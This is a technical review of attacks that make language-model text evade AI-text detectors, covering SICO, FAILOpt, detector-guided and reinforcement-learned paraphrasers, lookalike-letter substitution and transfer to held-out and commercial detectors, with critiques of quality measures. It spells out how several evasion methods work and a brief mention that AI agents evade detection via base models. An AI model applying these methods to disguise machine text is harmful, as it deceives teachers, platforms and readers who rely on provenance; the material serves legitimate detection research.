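Galat and Rizoiu showed Claude five human-written passages per topic from the detector's training data and asked it to match their voice and natural imperfections. They expected at least 85% of the results to pass, since the detector had learned what human writing looks like from these passages, but almost none did. They argue that Claude copied surface features but still chose words with its usual probabilities, and that the detector had seen many human and machine texts of this kind and could separate them well. They didn't measure those probabilities directly. The failure agrees with SICO's ablation, in which unedited human examples didn't help the attacker either.

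Other results suggest that an old-fashioned style alone was not enough. Imitations of W. G. Sebald, whose prose is close to older styles, had a fool rate of 0.749 against the retrained detector, while imitations of Jorge Luis Borges had a rate of 0.030. Only 9% of stream-of-consciousness writing passed the detector with historical prose, but 65% passed when the instruction also required every topic to be told as a witness's story.

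When a text is unlike the detector's training data, its score is hard to predict and may go up or down. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that such texts reliably defeat the detector, but their own figures make this doubtful. Detectors trained only on the contest's data caught most texts written like an old novel but missed 93% of texts in a clipped, primitive style, all of which the retrained detector caught. The old-novel instruction's fool rate rose from 0.15 before retraining to 0.64 afterwards.

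Claude's plain writing, with no special instruction, fooled the first retrained classifier nearly three-quarters of the time. This rate follows from the result for translation and deliberate imperfection, which lowered the fool rate by 0.71 compared with plain writing, to 0.025. Against the same classifier, the instruction to write like an old novel had a fool rate of 0.50, and the one to match Claude's own period passage had 0.70, on fewer topics. Neither clearly did better than plain writing. Without the same comparison for the later detectors, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.846 is due to the instruction.

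The contest results don't settle the matter. An entry labelled as the translation method came third against the organisers' detectors in 2026, and one labelled as the period-passage method came ninth. The winning entry relied heavily on the witness stories.

### When machine text scores as more human than human text

SICO lowered the AUROC of the detector used in its search from 0.908 to 0.239 on academic writing, and both FAILOpt and the search by Shi and colleagues got below 0.5 on some of Park and colleagues' datasets. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked texts usually scored lower than real human ones. This is hard to explain if attacked text simply becomes human-like, because every detector would have an AUROC of 0.5, apart from chance variation, on machine text that was indistinguishable from human text.

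The bound of Sadasivan and colleagues also applies to a detector with reversed scores, whose AUROC is 1 minus the original. An AUROC therefore can't be lower than (1 − TV)²/2, which is 0.32 if TV is 0.2. SICO's AUROC of 0.239 requires a TV of at least 0.31, while the original texts' AUROC of 0.908 requires at least 0.57. So SICO may have brought the texts closer to human writing, but it can't have made them indistinguishable from it.

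Losing a shortcut can produce the same result. Take an invented detector that looks only at tone and gives formal texts 0.9 and casual ones 0.1:

| Texts | Share that are formal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 30% | – |
| Ordinary machine | 95% | 0.825 |
| Machine, told to be casual | 5% | 0.375 |

People vary in tone, while a generator with a fixed instruction writes casually nearly every time. The share of casual texts was 65 points below the human share for ordinary generated texts, and is 25 points above it for the attacked ones. A search tends to overshoot in this way because it rewards the lowest detector score, even when that is lower than the score of a typical human text.

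Text unlike the detector's training data can also overshoot, scoring as more human than human writing, because training didn't fix its score. Galat and Rizoiu's classifier had an AUROC of 0.9994 on texts like its training data. They report that it gave Claude's ordinary texts an average machine probability of about 1.00 and the translated, imperfect versions about 0.001. Their table of fool rates implies a smaller change in the same direction, with a rise of only 0.71. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore rules out a perfect imitation of human writing, but it doesn't show whether the text lost a feature the detector used as a shortcut or became unlike the training data.

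A defender could try to use the overshoot by flagging texts that look too human, but this would also flag many texts people wrote. In the example, flagging casual texts would catch 95% of the attacked texts and wrongly flag 70% of the human ones. SICO's reversed AUROC of 0.761 doesn't guarantee a useful detector either, since LogRank had a similar value and still caught few machine texts at a low false positive rate.

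Reversed scores also fail on ordinary machine output, which in practice arrives alongside attacked text. If q is the share of machine texts that come from SICO, the AUROC for the mixture is

(1 − q) × 0.908 + q × 0.239

At q = 0.5, this is 0.57 with the normal scores and 0.43 with the reversed ones. At q = 0.61, it is 0.5 in both directions, so neither the scores nor their reverse rank texts better than guessing. The detector would still separate either kind of machine text from human text fairly well if it were the only kind present. The defender also doesn't know q, which changes as people start or stop using the attack.

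Flagging both very high and very low scores avoids having to choose a direction. This works if human texts score in the middle, with ordinary machine texts above them and attacked texts below. But a good classifier gives most human texts a score near zero, which leaves little room for attacked texts to score lower. The invented detector has no middle range, so catching both kinds of machine text would mean flagging both formal and casual texts, which is every text. Where there is a middle range, an attacker who can see the scores can aim for it instead of the minimum.

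The defender needs a feature that human texts lack but that all machine texts share, whether ordinary or written to evade detection. The old detector's score alone can't identify that feature. Park and colleagues found that a classifier trained on only one of the two kinds of machine text was weaker on the other, while training on both kinds worked for both.

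## Testing whether evasion transfers to other detectors

An attacker who can't query the target detector has to search against a different one and rely on the resulting instruction to evade the target too. An instruction found with one language model may also work with another, and one found on news articles may also work on essays or product reviews.

Success at transferring across detectors, generators or subject matter doesn't imply success at the other two. The rules that Zhou and colleagues found with Qwen-max also helped Llama and DeepSeek evade the detector used in the search. This shows that the rules transfer across generators, but it doesn't show that they transfer across detectors. Transfer across subject matter has the least evidence, because Lu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both ran a new search for each type of task.

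### What a sound test requires

A held-out detector should differ from the search detector in kind and in training data. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of ChatGPT answers may have learned the same shortcut, and two statistical detectors may take their word probabilities from the same language model. Testing on a detector this similar is almost the same as testing on the search detector again. Many studies have some overlap of this kind. Lu and colleagues used six detectors, but these provide fewer than six independent tests, because two are RoBERTa classifiers with different training data and two others, DetectGPT and LogRank, both rely on the medium-sized version of GPT-2. The two statistical detectors that Park and colleagues used both rely on the small language model OPT-125M.

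A transfer test, like any test of an instruction found by search, needs new tasks and should allow only one attempt per text. Each detector also needs its own threshold, set on human texts before anyone scores the attacked texts.

The test needs to compare the attack with both the same task without an attack and the same kind of rewriting without detector feedback. A plain request to paraphrase lowers many detectors' scores by itself, so that part of the drop shouldn't be attributed to the search.

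Even a careful researcher can spoil a transfer test by trying several versions of an attack and reporting the one that does best on the held-out detectors. The researcher has then used those detectors' scores to select the attack, just as the search uses the scores of its own detector.

### SICO on six detectors

Lu and colleagues met most of these conditions in 2023. They built SICO's prompts with the RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers, then tried each prompt once per text on that classifier and five others. The table shows their AUROC results for academic writing by GPT-3.5.

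| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | SICO, direct | SICO, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier (search detector) | 0.908 | 0.879 | 0.242 | 0.239 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.848 | 0.623 | 0.099 | 0.332 |
| GPTZero, May 2023 | 0.779 | 0.631 | 0.184 | 0.290 |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 0.789 | 0.690 | 0.311 | 0.488 |
| DetectGPT | 0.834 | 0.569 | 0.441 | 0.149 |
| LogRank | 0.914 | 0.713 | 0.318 | 0.147 |

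Every held-out detector's AUROC fell below 0.5. The attack worked almost as well on questions and reviews, where no held-out detector scored above 0.62 against either version of SICO.

A plain paraphrase barely affected the RoBERTa classifier used in the search, but it lowered the AUROC of the five other detectors by between 0.10 and 0.27. Some of the apparent transfer in the last column would therefore have happened without a search. But SICO lowered each held-out detector's AUROC by at least 0.20 more than paraphrasing did, so the prompt's effect wasn't specific to the RoBERTa classifier.

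GPTZero was the only detector in the table from a company that specialised in detection, but it was a poor test of the attack on academic texts. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human texts, it caught only 6.5% of GPT-3.5's unaltered academic texts, so the attack could hardly lower its detection rate. The other two tasks are more informative. GPTZero caught 70% of unaltered answers to questions. The paraphrasing version of SICO reduced this to 0.5%, and the direct version reduced it to 21%. For reviews, the rate fell from 76.5% to 3.5% with the paraphrasing version and 0.5% with the direct one.

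Lu and colleagues also repeated the search with different search detectors, again for academic writing with the paraphrasing version. Each row of the next table shows how the prompt from one search did on all six detectors.

| Search detector | RoBERTa classifier | GPT-2 detector | GPTZero | OpenAI's classifier | DetectGPT | LogRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.239 | 0.332 | 0.290 | 0.488 | 0.149 | 0.147 |
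| GPTZero | 0.549 | 0.143 | 0.299 | 0.458 | 0.429 | 0.493 |
| DetectGPT | 0.291 | 0.361 | 0.244 | 0.483 | 0.174 | 0.173 |

The prompt found by searching with the RoBERTa classifier lowered GPTZero's AUROC to 0.290, and the one found by searching with GPTZero lowered it to 0.299. With 200 human and 200 machine texts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.026, so the difference is within sampling error. In 2023, an attacker could apparently evade GPTZero as well by using a free detector on their own computer as by querying GPTZero.

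The prompt found with GPTZero, however, was less effective against the RoBERTa classifier, leaving it at 0.549, far above the 0.239 from searching on that classifier directly. It also did much worse against DetectGPT and LogRank, although it was the best of the three prompts against the GPT-2 detector. GPTZero had the lowest AUROC of the six detectors on unaltered texts, and a detector that separates human and machine texts poorly may give the search less useful feedback. With only three search detectors to compare, this is a guess.

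Changing the generator also affects transfer. Lu and colleagues ran new searches with other models, keeping the RoBERTa classifier as the search detector. With Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, SICO lowered the search detector's AUROC to 0.393 but lowered the GPT-2 detector's only from 0.848 to 0.777. GPT-4 evaded the search detector better than GPT-3.5 on academic writing, but its texts were easier to detect with DetectGPT and LogRank on all three tasks. Better evasion of the search detector therefore doesn't guarantee better evasion of other detectors. Each model got its own prompt, so these experiments don't test whether a prompt transfers between generators.

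### How much of the drop carries over

One way to measure transfer is to divide the fall in the held-out detector's AUROC by the fall in the search detector's:

share carried over = (Aₕ − Aₕ′) / (Aₛ − Aₛ′)

Here Aₛ and Aₛ′ are the search detector's AUROC before and after the attack, and Aₕ and Aₕ′ are the held-out detector's. A share of 0 means the attack didn't change the held-out detector's AUROC, and 1 means both AUROCs fell equally. The share exceeds 1 if the held-out detector's AUROC falls more than the search detector's, and it is negative if the held-out detector's AUROC rises. It becomes unreliable when the search detector's AUROC hardly falls, because the denominator is then small.

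Park and colleagues searched for FAILOpt's rules with the same RoBERTa classifier and also tested the resulting texts on DetectGPT and a simple perplexity detector. On ELI5 questions with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the search detector's AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.782, a drop of 0.152 before rounding. The perplexity detector's fell from 0.979 to 0.894, or by 0.085, so its share is 0.085/0.152, or 0.56. The same calculation for their other results gives these shares:

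| Generator | Held-out detector | ELI5 questions | XSum news | SQuAD articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | DetectGPT | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Perplexity | 1.16 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | DetectGPT | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Park and colleagues conclude that FAILOpt transfers weakly. They say its effect doesn't generalise with the March version and is smaller on DetectGPT with the June version. They think this supports their explanation based on prompt-specific shortcuts.

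In the March results, plain paraphrasing, which uses no detector feedback, lowered DetectGPT's AUROC on questions from 0.914 to 0.783, whereas FAILOpt lowered it only to 0.871. An attacker with no access to DetectGPT would therefore have done better to paraphrase. The two attacks were about equally effective against the perplexity detector.

Transfer looks much stronger in the June results. On questions, FAILOpt lowered the perplexity detector's AUROC to 0.557, while plain paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.937, so rewriting in general can't explain the fall. DetectGPT held up better, but at the threshold that had worked best on unaltered texts, FAILOpt made it miss 49% of the answers it had originally caught, compared with 27% for plain paraphrasing. FAILOpt's transfer therefore depended heavily on both the generator and the held-out detector, and a study that used only one version of GPT-3.5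 could have reached the opposite conclusion.

SICO's evasion mostly transferred more strongly in the tests by Lu and colleagues. When the paraphrasing version was used on academic writing, the shares ranged from 0.45 for OpenAI's classifier to 1.15 for LogRank. Measured from a plain paraphrase instead of the unaltered text, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.88. This lower range better measures what the search itself contributed.

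SICO's results differed greatly between two studies. Both tested its direct version on ELI5 questions, with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the same search detector. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.497, a share of 1.21. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, DetectGPT's AUROC fell only from 0.914 to 0.906, a share of 0.05, and the perplexity detector's fell only from 0.979 to 0.975. Park and colleagues gave SICO fewer examples, asked for longer texts, and ran DetectGPT with a different language model. Neither study changed these settings one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered. The share therefore depends on the experimental set-up as well as the attack.

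### When a held-out detector catches more

An attack can also make AI text easier for a held-out detector to catch. Zhou and colleagues searched with the same RoBERTa classifier and tested the resulting texts on three other trained detectors. RADAR was trained against a paraphraser that was repeatedly updated to evade it, DeTeCtive learns to distinguish the writing styles of different authors, and MPU uses a training method designed to improve detection of short texts. The table shows the percentage of 200 texts that each detector flagged. HMGC, an attack from 2024, replaces the words with the most influence on the search detector's result until that detector no longer flags the text.

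| Generator | Attack | Search detector | RADAR | DeTeCtive | MPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | None | 27.0 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 80.5 |
| | HMGC | 0.0 | 47.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| | SICO | 19.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| | Rules and retrieved examples | 21.5 | 34.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 38.5 | 48.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| | HMGC | 0.0 | 60.5 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| | SICO | 0.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 61.5 |
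| | Rules and retrieved examples | 11.5 | 62.5 | 91.5 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 10.5 | 56.5 | 90.0 | 39.0 |
| | HMGC | 0.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 | 38.0 |
| | SICO | 0.0 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 26.5 |
| | Rules and retrieved examples | 3.0 | 22.0 | 75.5 | 6.5 |

An attack can evade one detector perfectly without transferring usefully to others. HMGC got every text past the search detector, but it made almost no difference to MPU and never lowered the number of texts that RADAR or DeTeCtive flagged.

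SICO did worse, raising the average percentage of texts flagged by the three held-out detectors for every generator (from 72% to 89% for Qwen-max, for example). It still helped against MPU, but RADAR flagged between 92% and 100% of SICO's texts, compared with between 36.5% and 56.5% of the unaltered ones. The search detector flagged none of SICO's texts from Llama and DeepSeek, so an attacker who saw only that result would not have known that the other detectors were flagging more texts on average.

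Zhou and colleagues think that SICO's examples don't teach a generator features that work on unfamiliar detectors. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Lu and colleagues, in which SICO succeeded against all five held-out detectors. Another possible explanation is that RADAR was trained to recognise machine paraphrases, which SICO uses to build its examples. But paraphrasing alone isn't enough to explain the result, because RADAR flagged only 34.5% of Qwen-max's texts after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them.

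Zhou and colleagues' method, which uses rules and retrieved examples, transferred better than SICO. It lowered the average detection rate of the three held-out detectors from 72% to 49% for Qwen-max, from 78% to 59% for Llama and from 62% to 35% for DeepSeek. The search had not used Llama, DeepSeek or any of these detectors, so the results for those two models show transfer to both a new generator and new detectors. However, RADAR caught more of Llama's texts with the attack (62.5%) than without it (48.0%). The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

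Retrieved examples had weakened the attack against the search detector, but they helped a great deal against RADAR, which flagged 99.5% of Llama's texts when the attack used the rules alone. But DeTeCtive flagged fewer of Qwen-max's texts without the examples (61.5%) than with them (81.0%). An attacker who can't query the target detector therefore doesn't know whether to include the examples.

All these figures use a threshold of 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many human texts each detector would flag at that threshold. DeTeCtive might be an excellent detector, or it might flag nearly everything. The changes between rows still show how each attack affected a detector, but the percentages can't show which detector would be most useful in practice.

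### Paraphrases that aim to transfer

Two later attacks train or guide a paraphraser instead of searching for an instruction, and their studies measured transfer at a false positive rate of 1%. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* that their attack is universal, meaning that a paraphrase guided by one detector evades a wide range of others.

The attack steers the paraphraser one token at a time. Llama-3-8B is told to rephrase a machine-written text, and at each step it proposes up to 50 likely next tokens. The attack adds each candidate to the text written so far, scores the result with the search detector, and keeps the token with the lowest score. The attacker needs the paraphraser's list of probable tokens but no gradients or training. A 300-token paraphrase can take 300 × 50 = 15,000 detector queries, so the attacker almost has to run the search detector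 locally.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 machine texts from MAGE, a benchmark of human and machine texts from many sources. Its creators also released a trained classifier called MAGE. For the two watermark detectors, a watermarked Llama model wrote new texts. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The search used scores from OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector, which was originally built to detect GPT-2 text.

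| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (search detector) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR (a statistical detector) | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

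Cheng and colleagues report an average relative fall of 87.9% in the detection rate. This average includes the detector used in the search, which doesn't test transfer, but without it the average is still about 86%. A bigger problem is that most of the detectors were weak to begin with. RADAR caught only 12.4% of the unaltered texts, so a relative fall of 64% means it missed about eight more texts in a hundred. MAGE is the most convincing case among the detectors that don't use watermarks, because its detection rate fell from 77% to 14%. The attack also worked when other detectors guided the search, but MAGE then still caught 20% to 29% of the texts.

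The claim of universality is weakest for RADAR. Its AUROC was 0.767 without an attack and 0.768 after the guided paraphrase, so its overall ability to rank texts hadn't changed. Plain paraphrasing with Llama raised the AUROC to 0.881, so the detector's guidance did have an effect, but it only cancelled that increase. Even when RADAR guided the attack, its AUROC fell only to 0.723.

Paraphrasing is a simpler explanation for the watermark results than detectors having similar criteria for human writing. The paraphraser replaces many of the watermarked tokens with its own wording, which has no watermark. Plain paraphrasing reduced detection of the KGW watermark from 100% to 29.5%. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite watermarked text from GPT-2, the detection rate fell from 99% to 18% with a plain paraphrase and to 14% with SICO. In both studies, most of the fall came from rewriting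 with a different model rather than from the search.

*StealthRL* describes an attack that queries detectors in advance, while training a paraphraser with reinforcement learning. The paraphraser is based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It writes eight versions of each of 10,000 machine-written texts and receives a higher reward for versions with lower detector scores. The score is a weighted average of OpenAI's RoBERTa-large classifier (0.6) and Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector (0.4). Similarity to the original text also counts toward the reward, but only a tenth as much. Combining the two detectors should discourage tricks that fool only one of them.

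Three passes through the training texts produce 240,000 paraphrases, and scoring each with both detectors yields 480,000 scores. The token-by-token attack could use that many on 32 texts of 300 tokens each. After training, the paraphraser needs no detector queries and writes only one version of each text.

The test used 14,656 machine-written texts from MAGE and thresholds based on 15,310 human-written ones. The reward did not use Binoculars or MAGE's classifier. The last column shows results for an unrelated attack that replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and uses no detector feedback.

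| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | *StealthRL* | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (used in training) | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (used in training) | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars (held out) | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MAGE (held out) | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 13.6% |

Two more runs with different random choices gave almost identical averages, so the result isn't due to a lucky set of paraphrases. Both held-out detectors caught far fewer texts than they did after plain paraphrasing, which is clear evidence that the evasion transfers.

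That transfer is more impressive for some detectors than for others. Training against Fast-DetectGPT may have made success on Binoculars almost automatic. Both are statistical detectors, and in this test Binoculars used two GPT-2 models. The paraphrases had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 149, compared with 27 for the original texts, and text that much less predictable will get past a detector based on GPT-2's predictions. The lookalike letters raised perplexity to 146 and had the same effect on Binoculars, without imitating human writing at all.

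MAGE's classifier is a better test because it differs more from the two training detectors and started with a high detection rate. It caught only 8.9% of the paraphrases, but its AUROC was still 0.891, so most of them still scored higher than most human texts. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 27%, so an operator who tolerates more false alarms would catch some of the paraphrases it had missed.

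The two studies use the same benchmark and some of the same detectors, but their text samples and paraphrasers differ, so it isn't clear which attack transfers better. *StealthRL* reports that Cheng and colleagues' method leaves MAGE with a detection rate of 66.6%, but the version it tested only picks the best of four complete paraphrases, without using the detector to choose each token. In the original study, token-by-token guidance left MAGE at 14.2%, much closer to the trained paraphraser's 8.9%.

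The comparison doesn't show whether training on several detectors improves transfer either. When AuthorMist was trained on RoBERTa alone, MAGE's detection rate was 65.1%, but AuthorMist also uses a different model and training set-up. A fair test would train the same paraphraser twice, once with each reward, and change nothing else.

### Commercial detectors

A closed commercial detector is the hardest test of transfer. The attacker doesn't know its training data or design, and often doesn't know its threshold. The company can also replace the detector without notice. The best commercial detectors start with very high detection rates, so an attack can't appear to succeed just because the detector would have missed the text anyway. The GPTZero results from Lu and colleagues are useful evidence about one product in May 2023, but not about what would happen today.

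In more recent figures from Ameen and colleagues, the share of answers that QuillBot's detector scored at 50% or higher fell from 71% to 8% after Gemini rewrote them in the style of named authors. Scores fell for 711 answers, stayed the same for 184 and rose for 96, most of which had scored below 20% before the rewrite.

These results show that a change of style can get text past a commercial detector, but they don't test transfer, because the study didn't search for evasive instructions. It also included no human-written texts, so the false positive rate at a 50% threshold is unknown. Ameen and colleagues scored each text once by hand, and their records don't include the version of Gemini or the dates of the tests. Someone who repeated the experiment might therefore be testing a different generator and detector.

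Similar imitation was much less successful in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, where Pangram and GPTZero each flagged more than 90% of the texts written from instructions and a few examples. The generators, authors and types of text were different, so the gap doesn't prove that Pangram and GPTZero are better than QuillBot's detector. But it is a good reason not to assume that a result on one commercial detector holds for all of them.

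Switching to a different model may evade detectors more reliably than changing the style of the same model's text. Dhingra and Pruthi report that AI agents can evade detection with the help of base models. This is consistent with tests by Xu and colleagues, in which GPTZero and Pangram scored base models' text as very human-like.

Informal demonstrations are weaker evidence. In LaunchDarkly's tutorial, for example, the optimiser gets its scores from the commercial detector itself, so a low final score would show that the search worked but not that the instruction evades other detectors. To test transfer, someone would have to find an instruction using an open detector, freeze it, and submit one text per new task to several current commercial detectors, along with enough human texts to measure each detector's false positive rate. None of these studies has run this test on a current commercial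 detector.

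## Evasion strength against text quality

A detection rate shows how well an attack hides where a text came from, but not whether anyone would want to use the text. An instruction can lower a detector's score by making an essay clumsy, chatty or false. Judging an attack therefore also requires a measure of quality, and quality has several parts that can change independently of each other.

### What the common measures miss

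Fluency means a text reads as correct, natural language. Faithfulness means a rewrite still makes the original's claims. A text completes its task if it does what the request asked, such as answering a question. Its register, meaning tone and level of formality, should suit the reader and occasion. Diversity means variation, both within one text and among all the texts a generator writes. For example, a teacher who reads thirty essays will notice if they all open with the same kind of joke.

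Researchers mostly use five measures, and none of them covers all of this:

| Measure | Fluency | Faithfulness | Task | Register | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Roughly | No | No | No | No |
| Embedding similarity | No | Roughly | No | No | No |
| BERTScore | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Model judge | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Not from single texts |
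| Human rating | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Not from single texts |

Nonsense has very high perplexity, so the measure gives a rough warning when fluency collapses. But false or irrelevant sentences can have low perplexity, and moderately high values are ambiguous. *STYLESHIELD* (Zheng, 2026) describes a system that rewrites Chinese machine text to evade detectors. The original machine texts had an average perplexity of 10.7, compared with 16.5 for comparable human texts and about 21 for the rewrites. Zheng interprets the rise as a gain in human-like variety, but the rewrites overshoot the human average, and perplexity can't distinguish lively wording from mistakes. Perplexity is also a poor fit for measuring quality in attacks on statistical detectors, because those attacks work by making text less predictable.

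Embedding similarity compares the meaning of two texts through the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. The measure mostly reflects subject matter, so a sentence that gets the facts backwards can score higher than a faithful paraphrase. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* gives the example of a sentence in which Alicia hands Marcus a camera. Swapping the names reverses the meaning, but the similarity is still 0.997. Using the same family of embedding models, Lu and colleagues found average similarities of 0.982 to 0.987 between GPT-3.5's texts and its plain paraphrases of them, and 0.964 to 0.976 for SICO's paraphrases.

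BERTScore compares texts token by token. It gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, finds the closest match for each token in the other text, and averages the similarities in both directions. Across 143 sentences, a deliberate error of meaning lowered BERTScore by 8.9% on average and embedding similarity by 3.9%. Errors that swapped roles lowered them by 6.1% and 0.5%. The two measures have different scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but BERTScore seems to respond more to small changes of meaning.

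BERTScore responds mainly to wording. One test sentence stated that a vaccine worked in adults but not in children. Swapping the two groups reversed the claim, yet the BERTScore was 0.934, while ordinary paraphrases of longer texts in the same study averaged only 0.854. BERTScore can also be far too low. Replacing letters with lookalikes barely changes how a text looks but gives the model unfamiliar tokens, and texts altered this way averaged 0.34.

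A model judge, a language model instructed to mark texts, did better on the lookalike letters, giving those texts 4.62 out of 5 for equivalence of meaning. But it barely distinguished between most of the other methods. On 300 texts, eight of the eleven methods scored between 4.86 and 4.99, including one that the researchers had trained without regard to meaning. The judge's instructions were to give full marks if only wording or structure differed, so a text with bad grammar or an unsuitable tone could still get full marks.

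Human raters can notice problems that automatic measures miss. Four native speakers rated 100 of Zheng's rewrites at two strengths. At the higher strength, their average rating for preserved content fell from 4.08 to 3.68 out of 5, while embedding similarity fell only from 0.935 to 0.928. But raters, like model judges, assess only what they are asked about, and a rater who sees one text at a time can't tell whether the generator always writes the same way.

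### How readers rated SICO and the searched prompts

Lu and colleagues had three people rate 600 texts, 50 from each of four sources for each of SICO's three tasks. The raters scored each text's readability from 1 to 5 and judged, yes or no, whether it fulfilled its task.

| Source | Readability: writing | Readability: questions | Readability: reviews | Completion: writing | Completion: questions | Completion: reviews |
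|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 3.52 | 4.12 | 3.42 | 70.6% | 100% | 61.6% |
| SICO, paraphrasing | 3.68 | 4.36 | 3.58 | 82.0% | 100% | 72.4% |
| SICO, direct | 3.84 | 4.28 | 3.70 | 93.6% | 100% | 69.6% |
| People | 3.92 | 4.36 | 3.60 | 98.2% | 100% | 73.8% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that SICO's texts are as readable and as useful as human ones. Their results support this for readability, where the average gap was less than 0.1 for both versions. But in academic writing, the paraphrasing version's texts completed the task 16 percentage points less often than human texts did. Counting each of the 50 texts once, that gap is almost three standard errors, while the direct version's gap of 4.6 points is only about one. In a smaller follow-up with 40 academic texts per method and two raters, the direct version's completion rate was 85%, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary.

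The raters didn't score the quality of GPT-3.5's ordinary output, so comparing SICO's texts with human ones shows roughly how good they were, but not how much quality was lost in evading detection. If GPT-3.5's unaltered texts were more readable than the human ones, SICO could have made them noticeably worse and still matched human writing.

The completion question also differed between tasks. For academic writing, it was whether the text was free of errors and in an academic style, which covers fluency and register but not content. For reviews, it was whether the text would influence the reader's choice of business. For questions, it was whether the answer was relevant, not whether it was correct, and every answer from every source passed.

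A published example shows what such a question can miss. A user asked why changing a computer's screen resolution would harm it. GPT-3.5's ordinary answer explained that it wouldn't, but the answer from the direct version of SICO warned of overheating and irreparable hardware damage. The search detector scored the original 0.99 and the new answer 0.00. The new answer would count as complete because it is relevant, even though it reverses the original claim. SICO's paraphrasing version kept that claim, perhaps because its input included the original answer. Neither this example nor the ratings can show how often such reversals happen.

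In a separate test, raters guessed whether a language model had written each text. They guessed that a model had written 52% of GPT-3.5's ordinary answers to questions, 14% of SICO's and 13% of people's. For reviews, the figures were 54%, 37% and 22%. For academic writing, they were 24% for ordinary machine texts and 18% for human ones, so raters could hardly tell the two apart even without SICO. SICO clearly made some texts look more human to readers, but this doesn't show that the texts were accurate.

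Shi and colleagues included unaltered text in their human evaluation. They had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, rate every text for the first 20 test tasks from each dataset. The workers used a scale of 1 to 3 for fluency (grammar and flow) and plausibility (whether the text was a believable response to the request).

| Attack | XSum: fluency | XSum: plausibility | ELI5: fluency | ELI5: plausibility |
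|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.87 |
| ChatGPT paraphrases its own text | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.35 | 2.95 |
| Instruction search | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 2.56 |
| Random synonyms | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Synonyms chosen with detector scores | 2.49 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The searched instructions reduced fluency only slightly, but plausibility on ELI5 fell from 2.87 to 2.56. Whether this could be chance depends on how far the three raters agreed. If their ratings were independent, each method had 60, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.09. If all three always gave a text the same rating, each method effectively had only 20, and the standard error is 0.16. The fall of 0.31 is therefore between 2.0 and 3.4 standard errors. It is probably real, although the table allows 16 comparisons with unaltered text, and one difference of two standard errors among 16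 wouldn't be surprising by chance alone.

A sample of twenty texts can reveal serious damage to fluency but can't rule out moderate damage. On XSum, the fall of 0.12 is at most 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the ratings are also compatible with a true fall of 0.3.

The raters may also have read quickly. Their base pay was five cents a text, which covers 18 seconds of work at the estimated wage of $10 an hour, though they also got a bonus. Lu and colleagues estimated 60 to 90 seconds per text for their own raters. On ELI5, the texts with random synonyms got the highest fluency rating, higher than ChatGPT's unaltered answers, even though some of the substitutions were plainly wrong.

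On ELI5, the instruction lowered the detection rate only six points more than plain paraphrasing did. Its text scored 0.39 lower on plausibility and 0.38 higher on fluency, so an attacker would have to choose between less plausible and less fluent text. Shi and colleagues argue that slightly worse text is good enough for spam. This is true, but a student gains little from a low detector score if the essay doesn't answer the question.

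### Weighted sums and hard minimums

An attacker who cares about quality can build it into the search in two ways. A weighted sum adds a penalty for poor quality to the detector score. If s(p) is the mean detector score of an instruction's outputs and q(p) is their mean quality, the search minimises

s(p) + w(1 − q(p))

where w sets how much quality matters. A hard minimum, or floor, leaves the penalty out and rejects every instruction whose quality is too low:

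minimise s(p), subject to q(p) ≥ q₀

Here are three invented instructions:

| Instruction | Detector score | Quality | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3.10 |
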